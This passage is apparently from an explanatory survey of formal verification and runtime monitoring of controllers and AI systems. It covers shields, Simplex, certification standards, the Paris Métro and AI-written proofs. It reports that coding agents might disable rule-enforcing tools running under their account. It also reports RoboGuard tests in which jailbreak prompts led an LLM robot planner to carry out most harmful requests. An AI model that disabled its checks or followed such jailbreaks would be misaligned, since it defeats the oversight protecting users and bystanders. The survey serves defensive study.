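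Training raised the agent's success rate from 66.1% to 93.5% on new problems from DafnyBench, a collection of verified programs. On SWE-Proof, where the programs are simplified models of real software projects, it rose from 56.3% to 100%. But when the agent also had to repair the real project, its changes passed the project's own tests for only 72.5% of the issues. The gap does not come only from errors in the models, because the repair task is harder, but it shows how much work can remain after every proof about a model succeeds.

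If a submission contains its own copy of the specification, the owner has to compare it with the original. It is simpler for the owner's checker to load a protected copy of the specification, the environment assumptions and the plant model. Necula's consumer similarly worked out for itself what the proof had to establish. The owner should also protect the checker's settings, since reducing the number of steps it examines could make it miss a failure that occurs later.

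Philipp's system lets the agents that write the code report that a requirement is unworkable, but blocks them from editing the approved specification. In tests with planted defects, the verified checkers stopped every attack, while the tools that enforced the rules failed in six places. Philipp fixed these, but acknowledges that the tools run under the agents' user account, so a determined agent could still disable them. Running the tools on a separate machine would be safer. Blocking edits also preserves any mistake already in the specification, so the owner still needs a way to approve corrections.

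### The debate over Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to apply the same approach to powerful AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that such a system should act only through a verifier, which uses a model of the world to check each output against a safety specification. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a related case in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). Omohundro argues that a complex system without a safety proof probably has weaknesses, and that sufficiently powerful AI will find them.

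Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. In his example, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain internal faults in the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this did not prove that the rover would land safely. By one analysis he cites, perfect software would remove only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

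Nora Ammann, who helped write the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, accepts that its guarantees are about a model, but replies that the model can be useful without being exact if it allows for everything the real system might do. That answer works well for the tank, where an engineer can measure the pump's output and put a limit on the draws. Dickson's objection still applies to a burst main, but the owner can name that risk and plan for it.

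The reply is weaker when nobody knows which variables to include. Dickson gives the example of proving that an AI chatbot's answer will not spread misinformation. The model would have to cover whoever might read the answer and what they might do with it. Even a true statement can mislead people in the wrong context, so writing the specification is as hard as building the model. Ammann agrees that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots and recommends it for areas that people understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

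Their disagreement about machines that make DNA shows how much depends on the choice of requirement. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless could require simulating its effects on a whole human body over several years. Ammann suggests proving only that a virus cannot enter human cells, although this requirement would also rule out some useful gene therapies. Dickson had already pointed out that a sequence could cause harm without a virus to carry it. Omohundro proposes a requirement that is easier to verify, which is that the machine makes only sequences on an approved list. The proof would then show that the machine follows the list, and human experts would still have to decide which sequences are safe to include.

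Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, says the internal numbers of large neural networks are far too complicated to reason about. Ammann and Omohundro reply that they do not propose to verify the large network, only what it submits. This answers the objection when the network submits a finished controller or plan that a checker can handle, but not when the network itself has to run the plant and is too large to verify.

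He also complains that advocates use narrow, well-understood problems to show the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to show it is important. This seems to be his strongest point. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together protect critical infrastructure, especially software, against attacks by people or AI systems. That would be valuable, but verified pumping stations and power grids would not prevent an AI system from persuading people to do something harmful.

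Dickson asks how anyone knows that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. This question applies even to a simple plant. Ammann suggests cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware. The tank's owner can compare the installed program with the verified one, lock the cabinet and inspect the wiring. Someone who uses an AI system over the internet can do none of this and has to trust the company that runs it.

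The tank's guarantee holds only while customers draw no more than the assumed limit, and a monitor can detect when they exceed it. Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring systems while they run, but says it would be pointless if we really had a guarantee, which would be true if the guarantee were unconditional.

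## Can the specification be enforced while the controller runs?

A monitor that measures the tank's draws can only raise an alarm. A similar program, called a shield, could sit between the controller and the pump, check each command before it takes effect, and replace any that could lead to a violation. The owner can then use a controller that is too complex to verify, because the shield is verified instead, and it may be only a few lines long.

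### A shield for the tank

The synthesis calculation for the level requirement has already shown which pump settings are safe at each level if customers draw at most 1 unit per step. The shield applies that result:

| Level | What the shield does | Possible next levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forces the pump on | 2 or 3 |
| 2 to 7 | Passes on the controller's command | 1 to 9 |
| 8 or 9 | Forces the pump off | 7 to 9 |

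The tank starts at 5, and every row leads only to levels between 1 and 9, so by induction the level always stays in that range. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller chooses its commands, so it covers a neural network, a hostile program, and the faulty controller that switches the pump off permanently after 1,000 steps. After that switch-off, the level can fall to 1. The shield then runs the pump for a step whenever the level is 1, which keeps the level between 1 and 3.

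The shield does not enforce the refill requirement. Suppose the level falls to 4, customers stop drawing, and the controller keeps the pump off. Both pump settings are safe at 4, so the shield never intervenes and the tank stays at 4 forever. The shield doesn't have to force a refill at any particular step, because a refill could always come later.

A deadline solves this by making the requirement a safety property. If the tank must refill within ten steps, a shield that counts steps can let the controller leave the level at 4 for eight steps, but must then force the pump on. Waiting another step would risk missing the deadline, because a draw could lower the level to 3 with one step left, and refilling from 3 can take two steps.

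The pump's four-step rest means the shield has to look further ahead. Customers can draw 4 units during a rest, so the shield has to keep a running pump on until the level reaches at least 5. It also has to block any start during a rest. With this shield and steady demand, the first tank controller starts the pump 180 times a day instead of 720, but the level now falls to 1 in every cycle. The redesigned controller also needed 180 starts but never let the level drop below 3, so repairing the design works better than shielding it.

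Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) show in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* how to compute shields from safety requirements in LTL. One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank whose inlet valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Their program combined the requirements with a coarse model of the tank into a 602-state game and built the shield in under a second. The shield keeps the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because the level must stay below 100 and three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres per second could add 6.

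They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, according to the model, no later actions could guarantee that a violation is avoided. In tests on small grid worlds, a simulated car, an Atari game and the tank, shielded learning agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned faster.

### Four ways to override a controller

Shields are one of several designs for overriding an untrusted controller. They differ mainly in what the engineer has to supply and in what happens when a command fails the check:

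| Design | What the engineer supplies | When a command fails the check |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | Safety formula and finite model | Shield substitutes a safe command |
| Simplex | Trusted second controller | Second controller takes over |
| Barrier-function filter | Barrier function | Filter changes the command as little as possible |
| Monitor from a hybrid-system proof | Proof about the plant's equations | Only actions that the proof permits remain available |

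As Crenshaw (2008) describes it, Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* proposed switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, a design called the Simplex architecture. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) explains that the designer identifies a recovery region, the states from which the high-assurance controller can always keep the system safe, and has the system switch controllers at its boundary. The paper gives the Boeing 777 as an example of the same idea, with a complex main controller and a secondary one that uses the simpler control laws of the 747.

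For the tank, the trusted controller could be the first one, which has passed the model checker. After taking over, it could keep control until the tank had refilled, whereas a shield for the level requirement returns control after a single step. But Simplex doesn't solve the problem of a tank that rests at 4, because nothing at that level triggers the switch.

A small recovery region can prevent the main controller from doing useful things. Abate, Feron and Coogan, in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, let the main controller take the system out of the region if it first provides a way back. At each step, the controller submits control rules for the next few steps, and a checker computes every state the system could reach under the permitted disturbances. If all of these states eventually lie in the region, the system applies the first rule and stores the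 rest. If the next submission fails the check, the system follows the stored rules back to the region and hands control to the backup.

The checker only needs to confirm that the route ends in the region. Its state records whether the run has broken the safety specification, and a violation can't be undone, so a run that ends in the region can't have broken the specification on the way.

A barrier-function filter uses a barrier certificate to decide which commands to allow, and it works well when commands are numbers instead of on-off choices. Suppose the halving plant has an input u, and its next state is 0.5x + u + d, where d is between −0.2 and 0.2. With the barrier function x² − 0.25, x must stay within 0.5 of zero. At x = 0.4, a command of u = 0.3 could take the plant to 0.7. The largest safe command is 0.1, because 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the filter changes 0.3 to 0.1. The earlier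 proof showed that u = 0 keeps the plant within the limit, so a safe command always exists.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes such a filter for robots in a competitive "touchdown" game. The filter searches for the safe action closest to the proposed one, and uses a fallback if it finds none within a fixed number of steps. However, the function used to judge safety and the fallback were both learned in training, so an owner who wanted a proof would have to verify the safety function first.

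The fourth design starts from a proof about a hybrid system, which combines the discrete steps of a program with continuous physical motion. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, use the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a simple set of control rules is safe, then derive a monitor that checks whether another controller's actions fit those rules. In their example, a car approaching a stationary obstacle may accelerate only if, one reaction time later, it would still have room to brake.

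Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and reacts within half a second. In the worst case, it accelerates at 3 metres per second squared but brakes at only 5. During the reaction time it would cover 5.4 metres and reach 11.5 metres per second. It would then need another 13.2 metres to stop. The monitor therefore allows acceleration only if the obstacle is more than 18.6 metres away.

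A second monitor checks whether the car's motion fits the equations, much as the tank's alarm checks the draws. If it doesn't, the proof no longer identifies which actions are safe, and Fulton and Platzer's learning algorithm may choose any action. A refined version rewards the learner for returning to conditions that the model describes. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield also stops restricting the controller once the plant departs from its model. Removing the restrictions may be acceptable for an agent learning in simulation, but a plant's owner would probably prefer to switch to the most cautious controller available.

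### Keeping an escape manoeuvre ready

A car's planner can propose several seconds of movement at once, so a checker can examine the whole trajectory before the car follows it. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) aim for what they call legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules.

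Pek and Althoff describe the method in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. The checker computes everywhere that other road users could legally go. It then finds the last moment on the planned trajectory from which the car can still escape, and calculates an emergency manoeuvre that starts there. The manoeuvre must end in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place. If the checker succeeds, the car may follow the plan up to that moment. If the checker can't verify the next plan, the car can still carry out the previous emergency manoeuvre.

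They tested this in 127 drives with a BMW 7-series, and the car remained safe in all of them. In one test, a deliberately malicious planner chose random speeds, swerved from side to side and accelerated towards a foam car. The emergency manoeuvre stopped the BMW just in front of it. In other tests, the BMW swerved to avoid a vehicle that cut in and a pedestrian who stepped into the road, although the researchers simulated how the vehicle and pedestrian moved. The checks took 13 to 26 milliseconds in the three scenarios they describe in detail.

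To see how often the system would intervene in ordinary traffic, Pek and Althoff applied it afterwards to recordings of a human driver on a 17-kilometre route near Munich. They report the results for the drive with the most interventions. The system would have intervened in 101 of 6,157 checks, or 1.64%. About half of these interventions were justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the car ahead. The other 54 were needless:

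| Cause | Needless interventions |
|---|---|
| The model lacked right-of-way rules | 33 |
| The solver failed to find an escape that existed | 14 |
| A vehicle drove off the edge of the map | 7 |

Because the system makes several checks per second, a rate of 1.64% could mean repeated needless interventions even in drives that averaged only 23 minutes. Many of them would have been brief, though, and several came from a single incident. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%.

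Pek and colleagues claim legal safety in arbitrary urban traffic. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, Benjamin Heydecker of University College London says more narrowly that the result applies in "certain specified road and traffic environments". His wording seems fairer, because the guarantee depends on the map, the traffic rules in the model and sensors that detect every relevant road user.

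### Making the controller supply evidence

Sensors are a particular problem for self-driving cars because interpreting their readings may take more complex software than choosing how to drive. Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor simple enough to verify will either miss real dangers or intervene needlessly. In snow, for example, a laser scanner receives reflections from the flakes. A simple monitor that reacts to all of them will brake on an empty road, while one that ignores scattered reflections may miss a fallen branch. Telling snow from a branch takes more complex software, which is harder to verify.

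An alternative called Certified Control applies Necula's approach to one action at a time. The main controller must send evidence with each proposed action, and a small program called an interlock checks it. In an example from *Certified Control for Self-Driving Cars*, by Jackson, DeCastro and colleagues, the controller proposes speeding up from 10 to 20 metres per second, which would raise the car's stopping distance from 10 to 40 metres. It sends a speed reading and selected laser points that show a clear road for 100 metres. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically so that the controller can choose among them but can't invent them.

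In snow, the controller removes the points it classifies as flakes and sends the rest to the interlock. The interlock checks that every remaining point is beyond the stopping distance and that the points cover the whole lane without large gaps. If neighbouring points are at most 10 centimetres apart in both directions, any nearer obstacle wider and taller than that would have blocked at least one beam. The interlock therefore doesn't need to distinguish snow from obstacles. If the controller removes a real obstacle's points, it leaves a gap and the check fails.

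Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The interlock accepted the evidence when the road was clear apart from confetti. When they altered the controller to wrongly filter out the cables, the interlock rejected the evidence. The interlock had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries, and they proved by hand that the code met its specification. A solver checked the geometric argument for rows of up to 99 points. The prototype did not sign its sensor readings, but a separate test showed that signing and verifying 100 points could take as little as 1.4 milliseconds.

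The guarantee covers only obstacles that are both wide and tall enough, so a thin pole could still go undetected. The interlock also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. A hostile controller could choose misleading points, such as ones where the beams pass through the gaps in a load of pipes. Requiring more closely spaced points would make this harder.

### Guards for robots directed by language models

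A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language needs rules that depend on its surroundings. A person standing in a doorway can change where it can safely go. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which starts with general rules such as not harming people. A language model that never sees the user's instructions combines these rules with the robot's current map to produce LTL formulas. If the map shows a person in region 2, one formula might be G ¬goto(region 2). An automaton then checks the plan from the robot's main language model, and RoboGuard replaces the plan if it breaks a formula.

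The RoboGuard tests covered seven kinds of harmful request, each with ten wordings, in three simulated environments. The unguarded planner refused nearly all the requests when users made them directly. With prompts designed to get around its refusals, it carried out 92.3% of them, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. Even when attackers could see the guard's internal state and adapt to it, only 5.2% of attacks succeeded. On a real wheeled robot, the same kind of attack succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it. RoboGuard didn't block any of the ten safe tasks in either setting.

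Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the robot's plan will always satisfy the formulas, so the remaining failures came from formulas that were missing or wrong. For example, the guard sometimes had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. The language model that writes the formulas is therefore part of the trusted base. When it wrote them without first reasoning step by step, the attack success rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

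Other guards check the robot's motion more directly. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes SanDRA, which lets a car take an action only if all the states it could lead to are within safe bounds. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) suggests that language models could help monitors predict violations earlier, but warns that the models may respond too slowly for driving or medical robotics. He argues that enforcement itself must remain formal, so that the monitor can discard an unreliable prediction and continue with its ordinary checks.

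### Bad readings and risky overrides

The tank's shield relies on its gauge. If the level is 1 but the gauge reads 2, the shield may let the controller leave the pump off, and the tank can run dry. If the gauge can be wrong by up to 1 unit, the shield has to force the pump on at readings of 2 or below and off at readings of 7 or above. The controller can then choose freely at four readings instead of six. RoboGuard has a similar weakness, but a wider margin can't correct it, because a person missing from its map won't appear in its formulas.

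An override also needs a safe action to switch to. If customers can draw 3 units per step, the tank has no safe action, so no shield can guarantee the level requirement. A car can usually stop, but Jackson and colleagues point out that braking may be dangerous with a truck close behind. They suggest giving the interlock its own sensor readings to check whether an intervention is safe. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its fallback has to keep it flying.

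Shutting down a component can be just as dangerous. The immediate cause of the Ariane 5 rocket disaster was an error that shut down the guidance system, although Jackson and colleagues note that the flight might have failed even if the system had ignored the error. A safety system also created the danger it was meant to prevent in the ACAS Xu encounter, where an advisory turned an aircraft back towards an intruder.

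### Controllers that depend on the override

Overriding a controller can reduce its performance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), a shielded controller for balancing a pole on a cart earned less reward than an unshielded one, though both were safe in every run. On a longer version of the task, the unshielded controller almost always failed, while the shielded one was still safe in every run. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a learner trained through a safety filter can eventually perform as well as other safe controllers.

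But training through a filter can teach a controller to rely on it. Suppose a learner always commands the tank's pump to stay off, and the shield turns the pump on at level 1. If the learner receives the reward for the corrected action, the reward doesn't teach it when to run the pump. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore say that the shield must stay active after training. Even penalizing the learner for each unsafe proposal doesn't guarantee that it will stop making them.

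*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) likewise warns that a controller may perform badly without its filter, but notes that this doesn't matter if the filter stays on. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), agents trained with a shield still performed well after the researchers removed it. When the researchers removed the shield gradually, the agents committed far fewer safety violations than agents trained without one, but they still committed some.

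If a controller has learned to rely on its shield for safety, a fault in the shield is enough to cause an accident, though the owner may assume that both would have to fail. Running the controller in simulation without the shield would show how much it relies on the shield. A log of overrides during normal operation would also help, since a controller that needs frequent correction probably can't be relied on to prevent an accident if the shield fails.

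## Do certifiers accept proofs in place of review and testing?

The tank's owner can decide alone how much evidence is enough. For an airliner or a metro, a safety authority or the operator's assessors have to agree, and they have usually asked for much more than a proof. Both industries now accept proofs as part of the evidence, but aviation authorities remain cautious about neural networks.

### What a certifier normally asks for

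Developers of airborne software in Europe and the United States follow a standard called DO-178C. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could cause a crash, to E, for software whose failure would have no effect on safety. At the higher levels, developers write high-level requirements, refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and then write the code. They have to trace each requirement to the code and tests, and the code back to a requirement. Reviewers compare each document with the one above it, and testers run the compiled program against the requirements.

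Developers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests executed. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a pump should run when the level is 4 or less and the inlet is open, three tests are enough for level A: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

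Measuring coverage would probably have exposed the tank controller's hidden rule. A test suite that ran for a few hundred steps would never execute the statement that switches the pump off permanently, so the developer would have to test that statement, justify it or delete it. Coverage is nearly useless for a neural network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* points out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

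### What a proof can replace

DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use proofs for much of this work. If the requirements and the design are both in a formal notation, a proof that the design meets the requirements can replace a human review of the same point. A proof about the code can replace tests against the low-level requirements. Airbus used proofs in place of unit tests for some of the A380's software.

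The developer must justify the result, show that the method is sound, and defend every assumption behind the proof. If the proof is about source code, the developer also needs evidence that the compiler preserves the proved properties.

Some tests remain compulsory because a proof is about a model of the computer. Developers still have to run the compiled program on the target hardware, which may reveal faults in timing, interrupts, memory or connections to other devices. This requirement seems sensible, given how many bugs Fonseca and colleagues found in the code that connected verified programs to networks and disks.

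A developer who proves the low-level requirements instead of testing them has no test runs from which to measure coverage. Under DO-333, the developer must show four other things:

- The proofs cover each requirement completely.
- The set of requirements is complete, with a required output for every input condition.
- The code has no unintended flows of data.
- The code contains nothing that the requirements don't call for.

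The tank's original requirements would fail on completeness because they allow the pump to be either on or off at levels 5 to 7. Filling that gap would require a specification nearly as detailed as the design, as did the strict test that Chockler and colleagues rejected. This would remove much of the freedom that makes an AI designer useful. The rule about unneeded code is a further obstacle for neural networks, because nobody can trace their individual weights to requirements.

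NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* show what a developer could submit. Engineers at Rockwell Collins applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a dual-channel flight guidance system, which computes steering commands for an aircraft. (Abstract interpretation computes safe ranges for a program's variables and can show, for example, that the program never divides by zero.) They then identified which DO-178C verification objectives each kind of result could satisfy. NASA cautions that this was not a complete certification effort, so the studies don't show that an authority would have accepted the results.

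### Qualifying the checker instead of the proposer

Developers who rely on a tool's output without verifying it must qualify the tool, which means providing evidence that it works as intended. A companion standard, DO-330, explains how. A model checker needs qualification if its result replaces a test, but a program that writes code does not, provided that developers verify the code as thoroughly as they would any other. This resembles Necula's division of labour between producer and consumer.

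Few formal-methods tools have been through qualification. NASA's *DO-330 case studies* therefore included simulated qualifications of the model checker Java PathFinder and the analysis tool CodeHawk, and NASA also commissioned one for Kind 2, another model checker. Lucas Wagner and colleagues describe two options for Kind 2 in *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* (2017). Developers can qualify the whole tool, or have it produce certificates and qualify only the program that checks them. The second option looks better for AI-written proofs, because the tools that find the proofs can change every month without affecting the qualified checker.

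The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has applied similar reasoning to AI tools. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation regulators, it writes that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification" (EASA, 2026). If an organisation relies on the output for safety without such verification, EASA says it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. A proof of the tank's two requirements would not be full verification, because pump wear would still need review or tests.

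### The record on the Paris Métro

RATP, the Paris public transport operator, has relied on proofs for longer than almost anyone, starting in the late 1980s with SACEM, a train-control system for a suburban line. Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, recounts that on-site trials revealed unsafe behaviour after the planned validation had finished. Experts then did proofs by hand and used them to fix safety bugs that the test campaigns had missed. After 26 years of operation, RATP had detected no unsafe behaviour.

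For line 14, a driverless line that opened in 1998, RATP required its supplier to use the B method for the software that protects trains from collisions and other dangers. In B, engineers begin with an abstract model that includes the safety properties. They add detail in stages until a program can translate the model into code, and at each stage they prove that the new version still meets the requirements of the previous one. The line 14 models had over 110,000 lines, which became 86,000 lines of Ada code. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who invented B, reported in *Formal Methods in Industry* (2006) that the project involved 27,800 proofs. Engineers had to guide about 8% of them by hand.

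The proofs replaced unit tests, but the engineers still tested the software's functions, its integration with other equipment and its operation on site. These tests found no bugs in the proved software. According to Bonvoisin, it had never needed modification by 2016. He works for RATP, which paid for the industrial version of the B tools, so his account is not independent, but nearly two decades of passenger service is still much stronger evidence than a laboratory benchmark.

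The line 14 software was correct partly because of how people built it, which makes it an imperfect precedent for accepting a finished design from an AI system. PERF, a later RATP method, is a closer precedent. European procurement rules prevented RATP from insisting on B, and some suppliers used other methods. In 2010, RATP's own assessors therefore began proving properties of software that suppliers had already written. A translator turns the code into a formal model, and a proof engine checks the model against the safety requirements under stated assumptions about the software's surroundings.

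Every time RATP used PERF, it found unsafe bugs that the earlier validation had missed and could fix them before the software went into service. The first use on a project cost about as much as conventional assessment, but later changes were much cheaper to check. Replacing validation tests with proofs cut the overall validation workload by about a quarter. The code need not have a human author, but the assessors' translator must be able to handle it.

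Signal interlocking is the logic that prevents two trains from receiving conflicting routes. RATP tried modelling it in B, but Bonvoisin (2017) explains in slides that the language was too far from signalling engineers' usual skills and that no supplier used it for computerised interlockings. RATP instead chose a notation based on Petri nets, which are diagrams of how a system moves between states, and added model checking. Thales used the resulting proof tools to validate interlockings on lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. The notation mattered because signalling engineers are the most likely to notice a missing requirement.

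A correct program can still act on an incorrect map of the track, so RATP separately checks each line's configuration data against rules written in B.

A metro is also an unusually closed and well-understood plant. Line 14 originally had 19 trains and seven stations on 7.2 kilometres of track, according to Boulanger's *Validation and Verification of METEOR safety software*. The trains can't swerve, platform doors keep passengers off the rails, and stopping is usually a safe response to trouble. Engineers had spent decades learning what can go wrong on a railway. A car in city traffic has none of these advantages. Even for the metro, Bonvoisin considered critical software almost mastered but the safety of the complete system far from mastered, and in 2016 RATP was still working towards a system-level proof.

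### What the rules require of learned components

As of late 2026, much of the guidance on AI in safety-critical systems is still in draft. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments on EASA's first proposed AI rules closed in March and that the agency had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The American body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a joint standard on machine learning in aircraft, which they had planned to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). By late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

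International standards bodies are at a similar stage. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026) lists a published specification for AI in road vehicles and a draft on AI and functional safety in general. The draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, so it may eventually affect the AI systems that design components as well as the components themselves.

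| Document | Is it in force? | Does the design's origin change the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published guidance, not law | Yes, for learned models |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | No, still a proposal | Yes, it adds requirements for AI-based systems |
| SAE/EUROCAE ARP6983 / ED-324 | No, still a draft | Yes, for learned models |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | Published strategy, not a rule | Yes, case by case |
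| ASTM F3269 | Published voluntary practice, revised in 2021 | Much less, if a trusted monitor bounds the behaviour |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published specification for road vehicles | Yes, for AI components in the vehicle |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published report without binding requirements | It separates AI in the product from AI used to develop it |
| ISO 22440 | No, still a draft | Possibly, through its appendix on tools |

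For learned components, the "yes" entries mean that a developer must document how the model was built. Under EASA's 2024 guidance, an applicant describes the model's architecture, traces the training data to its sources and records the training results. EASA does not accept systems that keep learning in service. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the agency would initially accept only offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before installation, and no learned components at levels A and B. The first edition of the joint standard covers only levels C and D, because its drafters couldn't agree on guidance for the two higher levels.

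EASA also expects applicants to put a limit on how much worse a model could perform on new data than on its training data. One formula in the guidance gives this limit as

√((d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N),

where N is the number of training examples, d measures how flexible the type of model is, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. With d = 10,000, a million examples and δ = 5%, the limit is about 0.23. A network that was wrong 1% of the time in training could then be wrong up to 24% of the time in use. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large models without an unreasonable amount of data, and suggests a large separate test set in the meantime.

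A closed-loop proof doesn't depend on the training data, so it is stronger evidence than an average error rate for the properties it covers. But it doesn't exempt the applicant from the other requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe formal analysis of neural networks as one of several compliance methods still being explored. They also note that developers and certifiers need enough explanation to justify the model's behaviour, with extra safety measures where full insight isn't possible. An applicant who offered only a proof and an unreadable network would probably not meet that requirement.

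The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual projects. In its 2024 roadmap, it favours existing certification methods where they work, and low-risk uses before critical ones. The best-documented case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA agreed to a means of compliance based on Collins's description of the network and its operating conditions, its account of the training data and process, and its test results for accuracy and reliability. The network is at level D, where DO-178C doesn't require structural coverage even for ordinary software, so the case doesn't show how an applicant could replace coverage in a critical function.

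The two authorities also differ about how much the development process should count. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the draft joint standard concentrates on process and gives the finished model too little attention. That view is more compatible with acceptance by proof, although the evidence the FAA has described is mostly statistical, such as expected error, confidence and sensitivity to small changes in the input.

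When a language model writes ordinary code, no learned component goes on board, so the developer can use DO-178C with the same requirements, reviews, tests and permitted proofs as for a human programmer's code. For a neural controller in a critical function, the more promising route is probably the run-time assurance in ASTM F3269, where a trusted monitor can hand control to a trusted backup. The developer can then concentrate the strictest evidence on the monitor and backup, but still needs the authority to accept that arrangement for the particular aircraft.

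## Does the approach extend to AI-assisted engineering and research?

On line 14 of the Paris Métro, engineers had to guide more than 2,000 proofs by hand. Work like this was too expensive for most software. The proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make proofs vastly cheaper, because a language model can write nonsense without harm if a small checker rejects every invalid proof. Within a year, AI systems were writing proofs that ran to millions of lines.

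### Proofs about compiled programs

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data into a library to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of these programs. Each proof shows that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, for every input under 64 MB.

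The researchers automatically converted the fuzz tests into formal specifications, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof for Rocq, a proof system similar to Lean. It also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

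"Does not crash" is a narrow property that a library could satisfy even if it misread a price of 100 as 10. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

Ruling out logic bugs requires a written specification of what the code should do. For zlib, the compression code in the Linux kernel, a public standard already existed, and Claude proved that the code conforms to it. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matches a formal description of Python's behaviour. Because that description could be wrong, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. OpenNET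 reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases, which leaves about 850 disagreements, all known edge cases.

All the no-crash proofs are about compiled code, so the owner doesn't have to trust the compiler. But the researchers compiled the libraries for RISC-V, a processor design that few desktop computers or servers use. The same library on an ordinary server contains different machine instructions, which the proof doesn't cover. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete program for x86, the design that most servers use. Leip says x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V.

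### What people still had to read for Signal

Google DeepMind chose a much more demanding property. In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced that a system of AI agents called AlphaProof Code had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. The work took four weeks. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, although the announcement mentions only "over three million".

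The proofs cover session setup and messages between two people. Among other things, they show that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages, and that a conversation becomes private again some time after a theft. These results assume that the attacker has no quantum computer and that the underlying ciphers are sound. A separate proof covers a future attacker with a quantum computer, but only for the secrecy of the initial handshake. It uses a symbolic model, which assumes that nobody can break the encryption without the key.

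The two projects differ in what an outsider has to trust:

| | Anthropic and Theorem | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Property | No crash, memory error or failed assertion | Secrecy and authenticity of messages |
| Program | 239 test programs for RISC-V | One command-line program for AArch64, the processor design in most phones |
| Trusted specification | Generated from existing tests | Written for Signal's protocol |
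| Trusted model | RISC-V processor and Linux | AArch64 processor, plus assumptions about ciphers |
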